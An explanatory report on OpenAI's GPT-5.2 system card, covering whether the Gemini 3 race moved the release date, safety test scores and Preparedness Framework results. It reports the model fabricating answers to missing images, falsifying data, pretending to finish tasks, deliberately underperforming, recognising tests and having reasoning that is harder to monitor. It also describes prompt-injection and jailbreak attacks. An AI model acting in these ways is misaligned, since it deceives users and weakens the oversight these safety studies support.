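# OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card and the race with Gemini 3

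## How GPT-5.2 was released, and whether Gemini 3 moved the date

GPT-5.2 is a family of large language models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released on 11 December 2025. It came in three versions: Instant, a fast model for everyday questions; Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers; and Pro, for the hardest tasks. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI called the family its most capable yet for professional knowledge work, such as building spreadsheets and writing code. The launch came 23 days after Google released Gemini 3, which had overtaken OpenAI's models on several public rankings, and ten days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" inside the company. OpenAI also published a 26-page safety document on launch day.

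The dates were close enough that people could naturally suspect OpenAI of hurrying. That suspicion combines three claims: that OpenAI moved the release date, that it documented the model less well as a result, and that the model was less safe. Any one of them could be true without the others. For example, a company could bring forward the release of a model it had already finished and tested, or write a poor report despite having months to prepare it. Journalists covered the date closely at the time, so there is at least some evidence to check on the first claim.

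OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is the safety document for GPT-5.2. In a system card, a developer reports a model's safety tests, their results and the safeguards it applied. This one supplements earlier cards. It describes OpenAI's safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and refers readers to their cards. The first part covers everyday safety, such as how often the model produces forbidden content, invents facts or misdescribes its own actions. The rest covers capabilities that could do damage on a much larger scale.

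That second part follows the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Version 2, from April 2025, applied to GPT-5.2. It requires OpenAI to measure risk in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (roughly, a model's ability to do AI research). If a model reaches the High capability threshold in any category, OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as High in the biological and chemical category and placed it below High in the other two. The framework requires OpenAI to finish the tests and put the safeguards in place before release, so an earlier deadline could leave less time for both.

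### From GPT-5 to the code red

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 97 days later, on 12 November. GPT-5.2 followed after another 29 days. Hall had already noted in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* that this second interval looked likely to be short. Google launched Gemini 3 during that interval, on 18 November according to PPC Land.

But OpenAI was under pressure before Gemini 3 was released. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage had flattened, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025). In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI grades internal emergencies yellow, orange or red, and the grade at the time was orange. In late November Altman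 warned staff to expect "rough vibes" from Google's resurgence, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025).

OpenAI's code red came on Monday 1 December. Altman's memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI would delay work on advertising, shopping agents and the Pulse news digest. The Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman wanted to improve speed, reliability and personalization. OpenAI's leadership had declared code reds before to focus staff on a single goal, chief research officer Mark Chen said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

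The fullest account of the memo is *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article. Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback and users' choices between two answers shown side by side. Altman linked them to LM Arena, a public website that ranks models by the same kind of head-to-head vote, where Gemini 3 had just passed OpenAI. Heavy use of such signals had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, so flattering that some users' families sued over delusions and suicides. Altman believed that OpenAI had since dealt with the worst of the problem.

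The instruction probably came too late to change GPT-5.2 much, because outside customers were already testing it. The article also describes a second model, planned for January, with better images, more speed and a better personality. Those aims match the memo much more closely than GPT-5.2 does.

OpenAI followed the 11 December release with the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* on 18 December. It covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for long programming tasks with markedly stronger cybersecurity skills. OpenAI still placed those skills below High.

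### The reports that OpenAI brought the launch forward

On 5 December, Tom Warren of The Verge published the most specific claim, citing sources who said that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up to Tuesday the 9th because of competitive pressure. They described it as the company's first response to Gemini 3 and, in the passage Hall quoted, said it was ready for release.

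These sources had the right model and week but were two days off on the release date. Hall's summary of the report also says the update would focus on speed, reliability and customizability, which sounds like the code red's goals for ChatGPT and not much like the model OpenAI launched, with its spreadsheets and coding scores. Someone along the way may have confused the memo's goals with the model's. That is a reason for some caution about the motive the sources gave, since a motive is harder for insiders to observe than a release date.

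The second report concerns a dispute among staff. The Journal reported that executives "overruled some employees who asked to push back the model's release", according to the full text that Low (2025) reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* two days before the launch. The only reason it gives is that the employees wanted more time to make the model better. In an article about coding customers and leaderboards, "better" most plainly means more capable or more polished. The article doesn't mention anyone wanting more safety testing, though its sources may have known more than they told.

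The dispute shows that OpenAI kept the date when some staff wanted a later one. The same argument could have taken place if OpenAI had chosen that week in the summer, so the dispute doesn't show that the date moved either.

### OpenAI's account

In a launch-day briefing for reporters, OpenAI's executives denied that Gemini 3 had moved the release date. Fidji Simo, then the company's CEO of applications, acknowledged that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months and does not turn such models around in a week. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, executives said it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, since the company develops several models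 at once. Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release, and said the company ships a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

Max Schwarzer, who led the post-training team (post-training is the later stages of training, which shape a model's behavior), went further, saying, "This specific week we talked about many months ago," according to VentureBeat. A spokesperson added that the code red concerned ChatGPT as a product, not only its underlying models.

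There is evidence that GPT-5.2 was in development for a long time. Kahn reported that "Alpha customers", including the legal startup Harvey, the note-taking company Notion and the file-management company Box, had been testing the model for several weeks. The card also includes measurements from trials that OpenAI ran on samples of ChatGPT traffic before release. The model's training data runs to 31 August 2025, while that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 stopped in September 2024, a change that Willison (2025) singled out as significant in *GPT-5.2*. OpenAI could not have added those eleven months of data in the ten days after the memo.

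### Where the two accounts conflict

Warren reported in The Verge, citing sources, that OpenAI moved GPT-5.2's launch date, but much of OpenAI's case answers a different claim. A company can move the launch date of a model it has been building for a year, and if anything, a finished model is easier to launch early.

Kahn fairly inferred from the customer tests that the model predated the code red, but the tests don't show that it predated Gemini 3. Three weeks before the launch was 20 November, two days after Google's release, so "several weeks" of testing could have begun before or after Gemini 3 came out. The data cutoff doesn't settle the question either. A model trained on material up to 31 August cannot have finished that training before September, so the last stretch of work fell within about 100 days of release. That is compatible with "many months" of work overall, but it doesn't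 show which day in December OpenAI had planned to release the model.

Simo's most quoted denial is narrow in another way, because it concerns only the code red. It would still be accurate if OpenAI had changed its plans in the thirteen days between Gemini 3's release and the code red memo.

The memo is the best evidence on this point. Goldman reported that Altman told staff on 1 December that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. The Decoder's *Altman memo* has the slightly looser "as early as next week". GPT-5.2 came out on the Thursday of that following week. The plan therefore already existed when Altman declared the code red, so the extra staff and computing power that followed cannot have produced it. This supports Simo's account. It is also consistent with Warren's, as long as the decision to move the date came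 before the memo or along with it.

It is unclear which model Altman meant. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that week on two projects, the reasoning model from the memo and another code-named Garlic. Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had described Garlic to colleagues in late November and wanted to release some version of it "as soon as possible". Palazzolo guessed that it might appear as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 by early 2026. Kahn later identified Garlic with GPT-5.2, and Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic on the eve of the launch. VentureBeat, however, described Garlic as a separate project due in 2026. Chen's remark bears on GPT-5.2's release date only if Kahn is right. In that case, Chen was talking in late November about shipping GPT-5.2 as soon as possible, which would be odd if the company had chosen the launch week months earlier.

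That leaves Schwarzer's statement as the only one that directly contradicts The Verge, and even it leaves some room, because OpenAI could have discussed a week without committing to it. The company could have talked about the second week of December in the summer, let the launch slip toward the end of the month, and moved it back up once Gemini 3 came out. This is speculation, but it would make everyone's statement true.

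Warren's sources were anonymous, and readers cannot tell how close they were to the decision. OpenAI's executives spoke on the record, but they had strong reason to deny a rush because the company faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, including one filed that same day. It seems somewhat more likely than not that OpenAI moved the release up slightly, mainly because Warren's sources were right about so much else. A single dated internal schedule could overturn that conclusion.

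Any change to the release date would have been small. A launch planned for "later in December" and carried out on the 11th moved forward by at most 20 days, and probably by less, since few companies release a flagship product between Christmas and New Year. Three weeks could still matter a good deal to a team with tests left to run, but they would not have been enough to complete an unfinished model.

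### Competition without a changed date

Even a release date fixed months ahead may be a product of competition. Simo told Axios that the company was proud of its fast pace of releases. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said on 9 December that a big part of the code red was to push the rate of improvement in the models, and promised new releases "fairly soon", according to Fortune (2025). This fits poorly with the spokesperson's emphasis on ChatGPT as a product. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, that Altman compares a new rival to a pandemic that one must fight at once. Five days after the launch, Altman told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, how OpenAI was fixing the weaknesses that Gemini 3 had exposed, naming GPT-5.2 as one of the launches involved. By then,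 Gemini 3 had done less damage than OpenAI had feared.

Reporting from 2026 adds some information about the model's quality but, it appears, nothing decisive about its release date. At a meeting with developers in late January, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing, which users found worse than that of the older GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) described weeks of complaints beforehand. Altman explained, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the company had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. The extra time that employees had asked for might have helped, but Altman did not blame the schedule. Simo and Lightcap have since left OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, and neither seems to have publicly revised the December account.

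## What the card reported about everyday safety

On the launch-day call where she denied that the release was rushed, Fidji Simo also told reporters that GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessors. According to Axios, she said OpenAI was "improving on pretty much every dimension of safety" and named self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Those three areas were sensitive because of the lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health, which Digital Watch described in *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. The card reported results on all three, so anyone could check her claim. It covers Instant and Thinking but has no separate safety scores for Pro.

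### Forbidden content

The main test covers disallowed content, meaning answers that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI gives the model difficult conversations modeled on real ChatGPT use, and an automated grader checks each reply against the relevant policy. The score is the share of replies that the grader does not find unsafe, so 1.000 is perfect.

OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and an older model has already misbehaved in the earlier turns. The mental health cases involve users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance cases involve unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A score of 0.915 therefore doesn't mean that 8.5 percent of ordinary conversations go wrong.

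OpenAI reported these scores for GPT-5.2 and its predecessor:

| Category | 5.1 Thinking | 5.2 Thinking | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit activity | 0.856 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.827 |
| Personal data | 0.931 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Harassment | 0.749 | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Sexual content | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
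| Hate | 0.824 | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.802 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.935 |
| Mental health | 0.684 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.995 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.785 | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.938 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on GPT-5.1 Thinking in ten of the eleven categories, and GPT-5.1 Thinking already had a perfect score in the other. The failure rate fell from 31.6 to 8.5 percent on mental health and from 21.5 to 4.5 percent on emotional reliance. Some of these gains made up for small declines between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hate, sexual content and emotional reliance. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Thinking had already improved on GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 Thinking improved further.

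OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports later tests that support the gains. These tests put the older models through long conversations with a simulated user who keeps pushing for a bad answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.975 on mental health, compared with 0.753 for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 0.953 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.857. OpenAI introduced these simulations ahead of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, so the improvement probably isn't an artifact of the original test set.

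Results from real use were more mixed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, used automated graders to check about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations with each Thinking model after its release. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, hateful answers fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 and harassment from 70.4 to 56.0. Disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7, although the hard-conversation test had pointed to a fall. Self-harm failures went from 5.5 to 5.0, a difference of about one answer in samples of that size.

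That paper also gives a reason to be careful with the card's main table. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the hard-conversation tests correctly predicted the direction of only 7 of the 13 large changes seen in real traffic, about what chance would produce. The tests are still useful for showing how a model handles the worst cases, but they are a poor guide to how often users will see a bad answer.

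### Where Instant got worse

Instant improved in five categories and declined in five. Its failure rate on hate nearly doubled, from 10.3 to 19.8 percent of the test cases, and on harassment it rose from 16.4 to 23.0 percent. OpenAI did not specifically explain either increase. It wrote that both versions "generally perform on par with or better than" their predecessors and warned that scores vary somewhat between runs. The card doesn't give sample sizes for these categories, so readers can't tell how much of any decline might be noise.

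Instant's score for emotional reliance, an area that Simo named, fell from 0.945 to 0.938, a drop small enough to mean nothing. But OpenAI's text says that both versions improved particularly in emotional reliance, and the table shows no improvement for Instant. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 had scored 0.976 in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI may have changed the test since then, but the three scores show no upward trend.

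Instant also became easier to jailbreak (trick into producing content it should refuse). OpenAI tests this by adding known tricks to requests for forbidden content. Instant's score fell from 0.976 to 0.878, which means about one in 8 attacks succeeded, up from about one in 40. It was still slightly more resistant than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, which scored 0.850. Thinking improved from 0.959 to 0.975.

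OpenAI investigated the drop and attributed some of it to grader errors. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some illicit requests, which the company said it would investigate for future updates. Instant's lower illicit score in the main table fits that account, but OpenAI didn't say how much of the drop came from each cause. In his review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the drop on Instant's greater willingness to write sexual text, but nothing in the card supports that link.

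The card reports that Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text in OpenAI's internal testing. The company said this didn't seem to affect other forbidden sexual content or content involving minors, though Instant's score in the category for minors fell from 0.957 to 0.935. OpenAI gives extra protections to users it knows are under 18, and for everyone else it added safeguards in ChatGPT that "help to mitigate the issue". It mentioned no equivalent for developers who build their own products on the model.

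Whether fewer refusals of this kind make a model less safe depends partly on who is using it. OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for early 2026, so it didn't object in principle to sexual text for adults. But that plan relied on estimating users' ages, and when GPT-5.2 launched, the company was still testing its age-estimation system in some countries.

Instant's largest gain was against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their inbox, and one of the emails might contain instructions to forward the rest to a stranger. On simulated email attacks, Instant rose from 0.575 to 0.997 and Thinking from 0.811 to 0.978. On attacks hidden in the results of other tools, Instant rose from 0.902 to 0.929 and Thinking stayed at 0.996.

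The weakness that let through more than two in five of the email attacks was serious, and OpenAI evidently fixed it for the attacks it knew about. However, the test cases came from the same data that OpenAI used in training. The company acknowledged that the tests therefore don't measure how the model handles new attacks, which a competent attacker would try.

### Deception fell in ordinary use and rose in some tests

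OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions the model took. Examples include fabricating a citation, misreporting what a tool returned, and claiming to work in the background when nothing is running. OpenAI published the following deception rates, for Thinking only:

| Setting | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
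| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding deception | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The traffic figure comes from OpenAI's pre-release trials in ChatGPT. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and flagged answers that didn't match it. This method works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. In a section added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. In some tests of deliberate underperformance, the answers were worse even though the reasoning showed no sign of intent to underperform.

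The true rate could therefore be higher than 1.6 percent. But the loss was concentrated in two groups of tests and seems unlikely to explain most of the fall from 7.7 percent. The later traffic study by Williams and colleagues also found low rates after release, with fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work each appearing in roughly a quarter of a percent of answers. The study excluded conversations with file attachments, so it provides little evidence about how the model handles uploaded images.

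The card's worst result came from a test with missing images. OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about them and checked whether the model answered anyway. The correct response was that there was no image. Under strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for its predecessor.

OpenAI argued that the strict format forced the model to choose between following the instruction by inventing a number and breaking it to report that it had nothing to look at. GPT-5.2 gave more weight to the instruction. Mowshowitz found this reasonable, since a prompt that permits only an integer leaves no way to report a problem. He suggested that users designate an answer, such as −1, for that purpose.

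In the lenient version of the test, where the model was freer to say that the image was missing, it still answered 54 percent of the time, up from 34.1 percent. Since about 20 points of the increase remained without the strict rule, that rule can account for at most about 35 points of the 54.5-point rise. OpenAI itself wrote only that the output rules "partly" drove the result.

Even the part that the rule does explain can cause harm. Developers often require a fixed format because other software will read the answer. If an upload fails, that software receives a plausible number with no sign that the model made it up.

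The coding result is harder to interpret. OpenAI set impossible tasks, and in some of them the request didn't match the code provided. GPT-5.2 Thinking tended to respond to these by trying to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI called this "arguably benign", because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. That is fair for those cases, but the card gives no count of them, so it's unclear whether the rate would have risen without them.

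Rates can fall in traffic and rise in these tests because the traffic rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. If one ChatGPT request in a thousand refers to an image that isn't there, a rise in made-up answers from 34 to 54 percent of those requests would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, too little to notice next to a fall of six points. The traffic figure is the better guide to what a typical user will encounter, while the tests better show what happens when something goes wrong.

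Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had focused its training on common tasks while the model's underlying tendency to deceive got "modestly worse". The first claim fits the numbers well, since both measures drawn from real use improved by more than half. The second is less certain, because the rate with a broken browsing tool barely changed. GPT-5.2 may also just be more inclined to attempt whatever it is asked, which would explain both the invented chart readings and the rewritten codebases. Matt Shumer, an early tester whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the model for being more willing to attempt hard tasks, which may be the same trait.

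### How much of Simo's claim holds up

The card's other results were mostly flat or slightly better. GPT-5.2 Thinking made factual errors about as often as its predecessor or slightly less often, and with web browsing its error rate was below 1 percent in all five subject areas tested. Thinking's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, barely changed, while Instant's score on the hardest cases fell from 0.208 to 0.172. Thinking's compliance with OpenAI's cybersecurity policy rose from 0.866 to 0.966 on prompts from real traffic. A measure of gender stereotyping improved slightly, from 0.0128 to 0.00997, and results on image inputs were about the same.

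"Pretty much every dimension" was a generous but defensible summary of the card's results for Thinking. Thinking improved in all three areas that Simo named. Missing images were a clear exception, and impossible coding tasks were a less certain one. The claim was wrong for Instant, which improved on self-harm and mental health but did worse on hate, harassment and jailbreaks, and did not improve on emotional reliance. Simo did not distinguish between the two versions, at least in the remarks that Axios published.

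## What the card concluded under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs the second part of the card, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In each Tracked Category, a model is High if its capabilities would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm. OpenAI classified GPT-5.2 Thinking as follows:

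| Tracked Category | A model is High if it could... | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Treated as High |
| Cybersecurity | remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws | Below High |
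| AI self-improvement | help OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024 | Below High |

The biology finding was a precaution. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.2 could give a novice that much help, but considered the model "on the cusp" of being able to. The company had reasoned the same way about GPT-5 in August, and it reused the safeguards from that launch for GPT-5.2.

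OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes those safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to keep its answers general on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model checks whether each answer is safe to show. OpenAI also looks for users who seek dangerous information and can ban them.

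The framework allows this kind of reuse, and in it OpenAI anticipates that most releases will need few new safeguards. Reuse makes sense for the monitors and bans, which can work with any model, but it makes less sense for refusals, which OpenAI has to train into each model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave safe answers to 92.1 percent of a set of prompts that testers with relevant PhDs had written to defeat this training, but the GPT-5.2 card has no matching figure.

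In the other two categories, OpenAI saw no "plausible chance" that GPT-5.2 would reach High. This was probably just an emphatic way of saying "below High", though the framework also uses the phrase to define its scope. The framework lists every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally as an example of what it covers, and OpenAI did run the tests. But its general rule covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's internal report on the protections for a release) already addresses the risks. Read strictly, that rule might have exempted GPT-5.2 altogether, since GPT-5's report covered biology and GPT-5.2 supposedly had no plausible chance of reaching High elsewhere.

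### The evidence on cybersecurity

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It measures these skills with three tests. A model has to excel at all three tests to count as High, but that may not be enough, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended target.

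In the first test, capture the flag, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking's performance on professional-level challenges strong but below its threshold. In CVE-Bench, the model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 8 points above GPT-5.1 Thinking but 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model OpenAI released in November.

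In the third test, the cyber range, the model must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed six of nine scenarios and Codex-Max passed seven. OpenAI added two scenarios in the Codex addendum a week later, which brought the totals to seven and nine out of 11.

These results make GPT-5.2 look unremarkable next to Codex-Max, but both were far ahead of OpenAI's summer models. In August, GPT-5's reasoning model could not solve any of the five range scenarios without hints. GPT-5.2 passed scenarios with the same five names. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had repaired at least one scenario in between, but it still shows a clear upward trend.

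Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 83 percent of attempts to find and exploit vulnerabilities, 100 percent of simulated network attacks and 73 percent of challenges in evading detection. The average cost per success ranged from $3.70 to $12.90, depending on the type of challenge.

Those rates are consistent with "no plausible chance" because the tasks were self-contained puzzles, whereas the High threshold concerns whole operations against defended targets. In Irregular's harder test, CyScenarioBench, the model has to plan an attack with many stages and recover when something goes wrong. OpenAI disclosed three months later, in the GPT-5.4 card, that GPT-5.2 had solved only one of its challenges, while GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11. GPT-5.2's result supports the December classification better than the percentages OpenAI published at the time.

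### Self-improvement and scheming

Four tests measured how well GPT-5.2 Thinking could do the work of an AI research engineer, and OpenAI again compared it with Codex-Max:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 Thinking's result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff | Highest of any model tested |
| MLE-Bench | Win at least a bronze medal in data-science competitions | About equal to Codex-Max |
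| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers from scratch | One point below Codex-Max |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Diagnose real problems that had delayed major OpenAI projects | Below Codex-Max, which led with 8% |

The last test is the strongest evidence that GPT-5.2 was below High. It contains 20 problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve, and the best model solved fewer than one in ten. The best score had been 2 percent in August, so progress was fast in relative terms, but the models were still far from replacing a good engineer. OpenAI concluded that it could rule out High capability.

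Zvi Mowshowitz inferred in his review that GPT-5.2 was no more dangerous than Codex-Max. He found it odd that GPT-5.2, the newer model, showed almost no gain on these tests.

Part of the explanation may be that Codex-Max can continue a task after it fills its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. OpenAI mentioned this ability when it reported the gap on CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex, which has the same ability, did slightly better than Codex-Max on that test. But it passed 8 of the 11 range scenarios, one fewer than Codex-Max, so this ability doesn't explain everything.

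The card also reports on scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that GPT-5.2 Thinking sometimes falsified data, pretended to finish tasks, or deliberately underperformed when doing so served a goal in its instructions. The model rarely tried to subvert its developers in secret, and it did not sabotage their work or try to preserve itself. Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming.

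Apollo added that GPT-5.2 Thinking may have been more aware of being tested than some earlier OpenAI models. This weakens the reassurance, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. GPT-5 had already provided some evidence of this, since it showed less awareness of being tested when it acted deceptively. OpenAI treated that as a sign that the model partly adjusted its behavior to the test, although a correlation can't prove it.

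### How much the card disclosed

For major releases, the framework commits OpenAI to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each Tracked Category, its reasons for deploying, and any other decisive context. If a model exceeds a High threshold, OpenAI must also publish information about the safeguards. It may summarize or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

The card gives the results in full. It describes four tests in biology, three in cybersecurity and four in self-improvement, and the work of two outside groups. It explains the limits of the cybersecurity tests particularly well. It also describes most of the scope of testing, but doesn't say which versions and settings OpenAI left out.

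OpenAI covered the safeguards by referring readers to the GPT-5 card, which explains at length how they work but not how well they worked with GPT-5.2.

The reasoning for deployment is the least developed part of the card. Readers have to infer the argument that the model was High in biology, the safeguards existed, and the other two categories needed none. The card doesn't state that anyone had judged the safeguards sufficient for this model. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, makes that assessment. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that the group had found the safeguards sufficient. The GPT-5.2 card doesn't mention the group or invoke the framework's clause on adjusting safeguards after a rival's release.

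The group probably reviewed the cyber results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the group and the company's leadership had reviewed the results of earlier models that fell short of High, though it names only GPT-5.2-Codex as an example.

### Refusals on a biology test

The framework aims to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. It therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, even if OpenAI has to build one specially. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" variant of GPT-5 for this purpose. The GPT-5.2 card mentions special prompts and software tools but no such variant.

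The omission affected a multiple-choice test that OpenAI created with the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to measure the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier models because it refused more often. OpenAI later reported that the model refused or deliberately limited its answers 30 percent of the time on this test, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex. The card states that no model beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent, but that GPT-5.2 Thinking would score 83.33 percent if every refusal counted as a pass.

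That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes the model knew the answer to every question it declined. It would surely have missed some. The margin over the experts is only 3.33 points, so even a fairly small share of wrong answers would have put GPT-5.2 below them. The test can't show whether the model outperformed the experts, but a version without refusals would have shown this.

The gap didn't change the outcome, since OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology. The next threshold, Critical, requires far more capability, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Refusals could have mattered more in cybersecurity, where a falsely low score might have kept the model below High. But OpenAI reported refusal rates below 4 percent on all its other evaluations and said it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

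These biology scores may also be a poor measure of real danger. In March 2026 OpenAI cited a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory. Of those with access to AI models and the internet, 5.2 percent completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not been High in biology after all, but it kept the classification for its later, more capable models, including GPT-5.2.

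### The missing Pro version

The framework also calls for testing at the "highest-capability tier of system settings". For GPT-5.2, that tier is presumably Pro, which the card never mentions.

OpenAI had handled this better with GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro was GPT-5 Thinking with extra computing power to reason along several lines in parallel. OpenAI didn't repeat the everyday safety tests on Pro because it considered the results for Thinking a good proxy. But it ran the biology tests on Pro, because the model was close to the High threshold and parallel reasoning can raise scores. It also stated that the High classification applied with or without the extra computing power.

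For GPT-5.2, the omission matters least in biology, where the model was already High. In the other two categories, OpenAI reported no results for its strongest version, and the GPT-5 card had none there either. If GPT-5.2 Pro works like its predecessor, parallel reasoning would probably help least on the cyber range, where every model already gets 16 tries at each scenario. It could help more on tests that score single attempts, such as CVE-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Pro seems unlikely to reach High given GPT-5.2 Thinking's scores, but OpenAI could have run the tests to rule it out or explained why it didn't need to.

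### The missing misalignment report

The framework lists several Research Categories, which are risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track formally. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. As a "potential response" to this risk, the framework calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High in any Tracked Category. The report would cover the danger that the model causes severe harm without a malicious user. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology, but the card mentions no misalignment report.

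The framework can reasonably be read as not requiring one. A "potential response" is weaker than a requirement, and OpenAI wrote that it would decide how this category should affect its governance as the category matured. The framework's main table of safeguards for each High threshold includes protection against misalignment only for cybersecurity, and there only for large-scale use inside OpenAI. For biology, it lists security controls and protection against misuse. This fits the risks, since the main worry in biology is a person following the model's advice, while a model with strong hacking skills might get around OpenAI's own monitoring.

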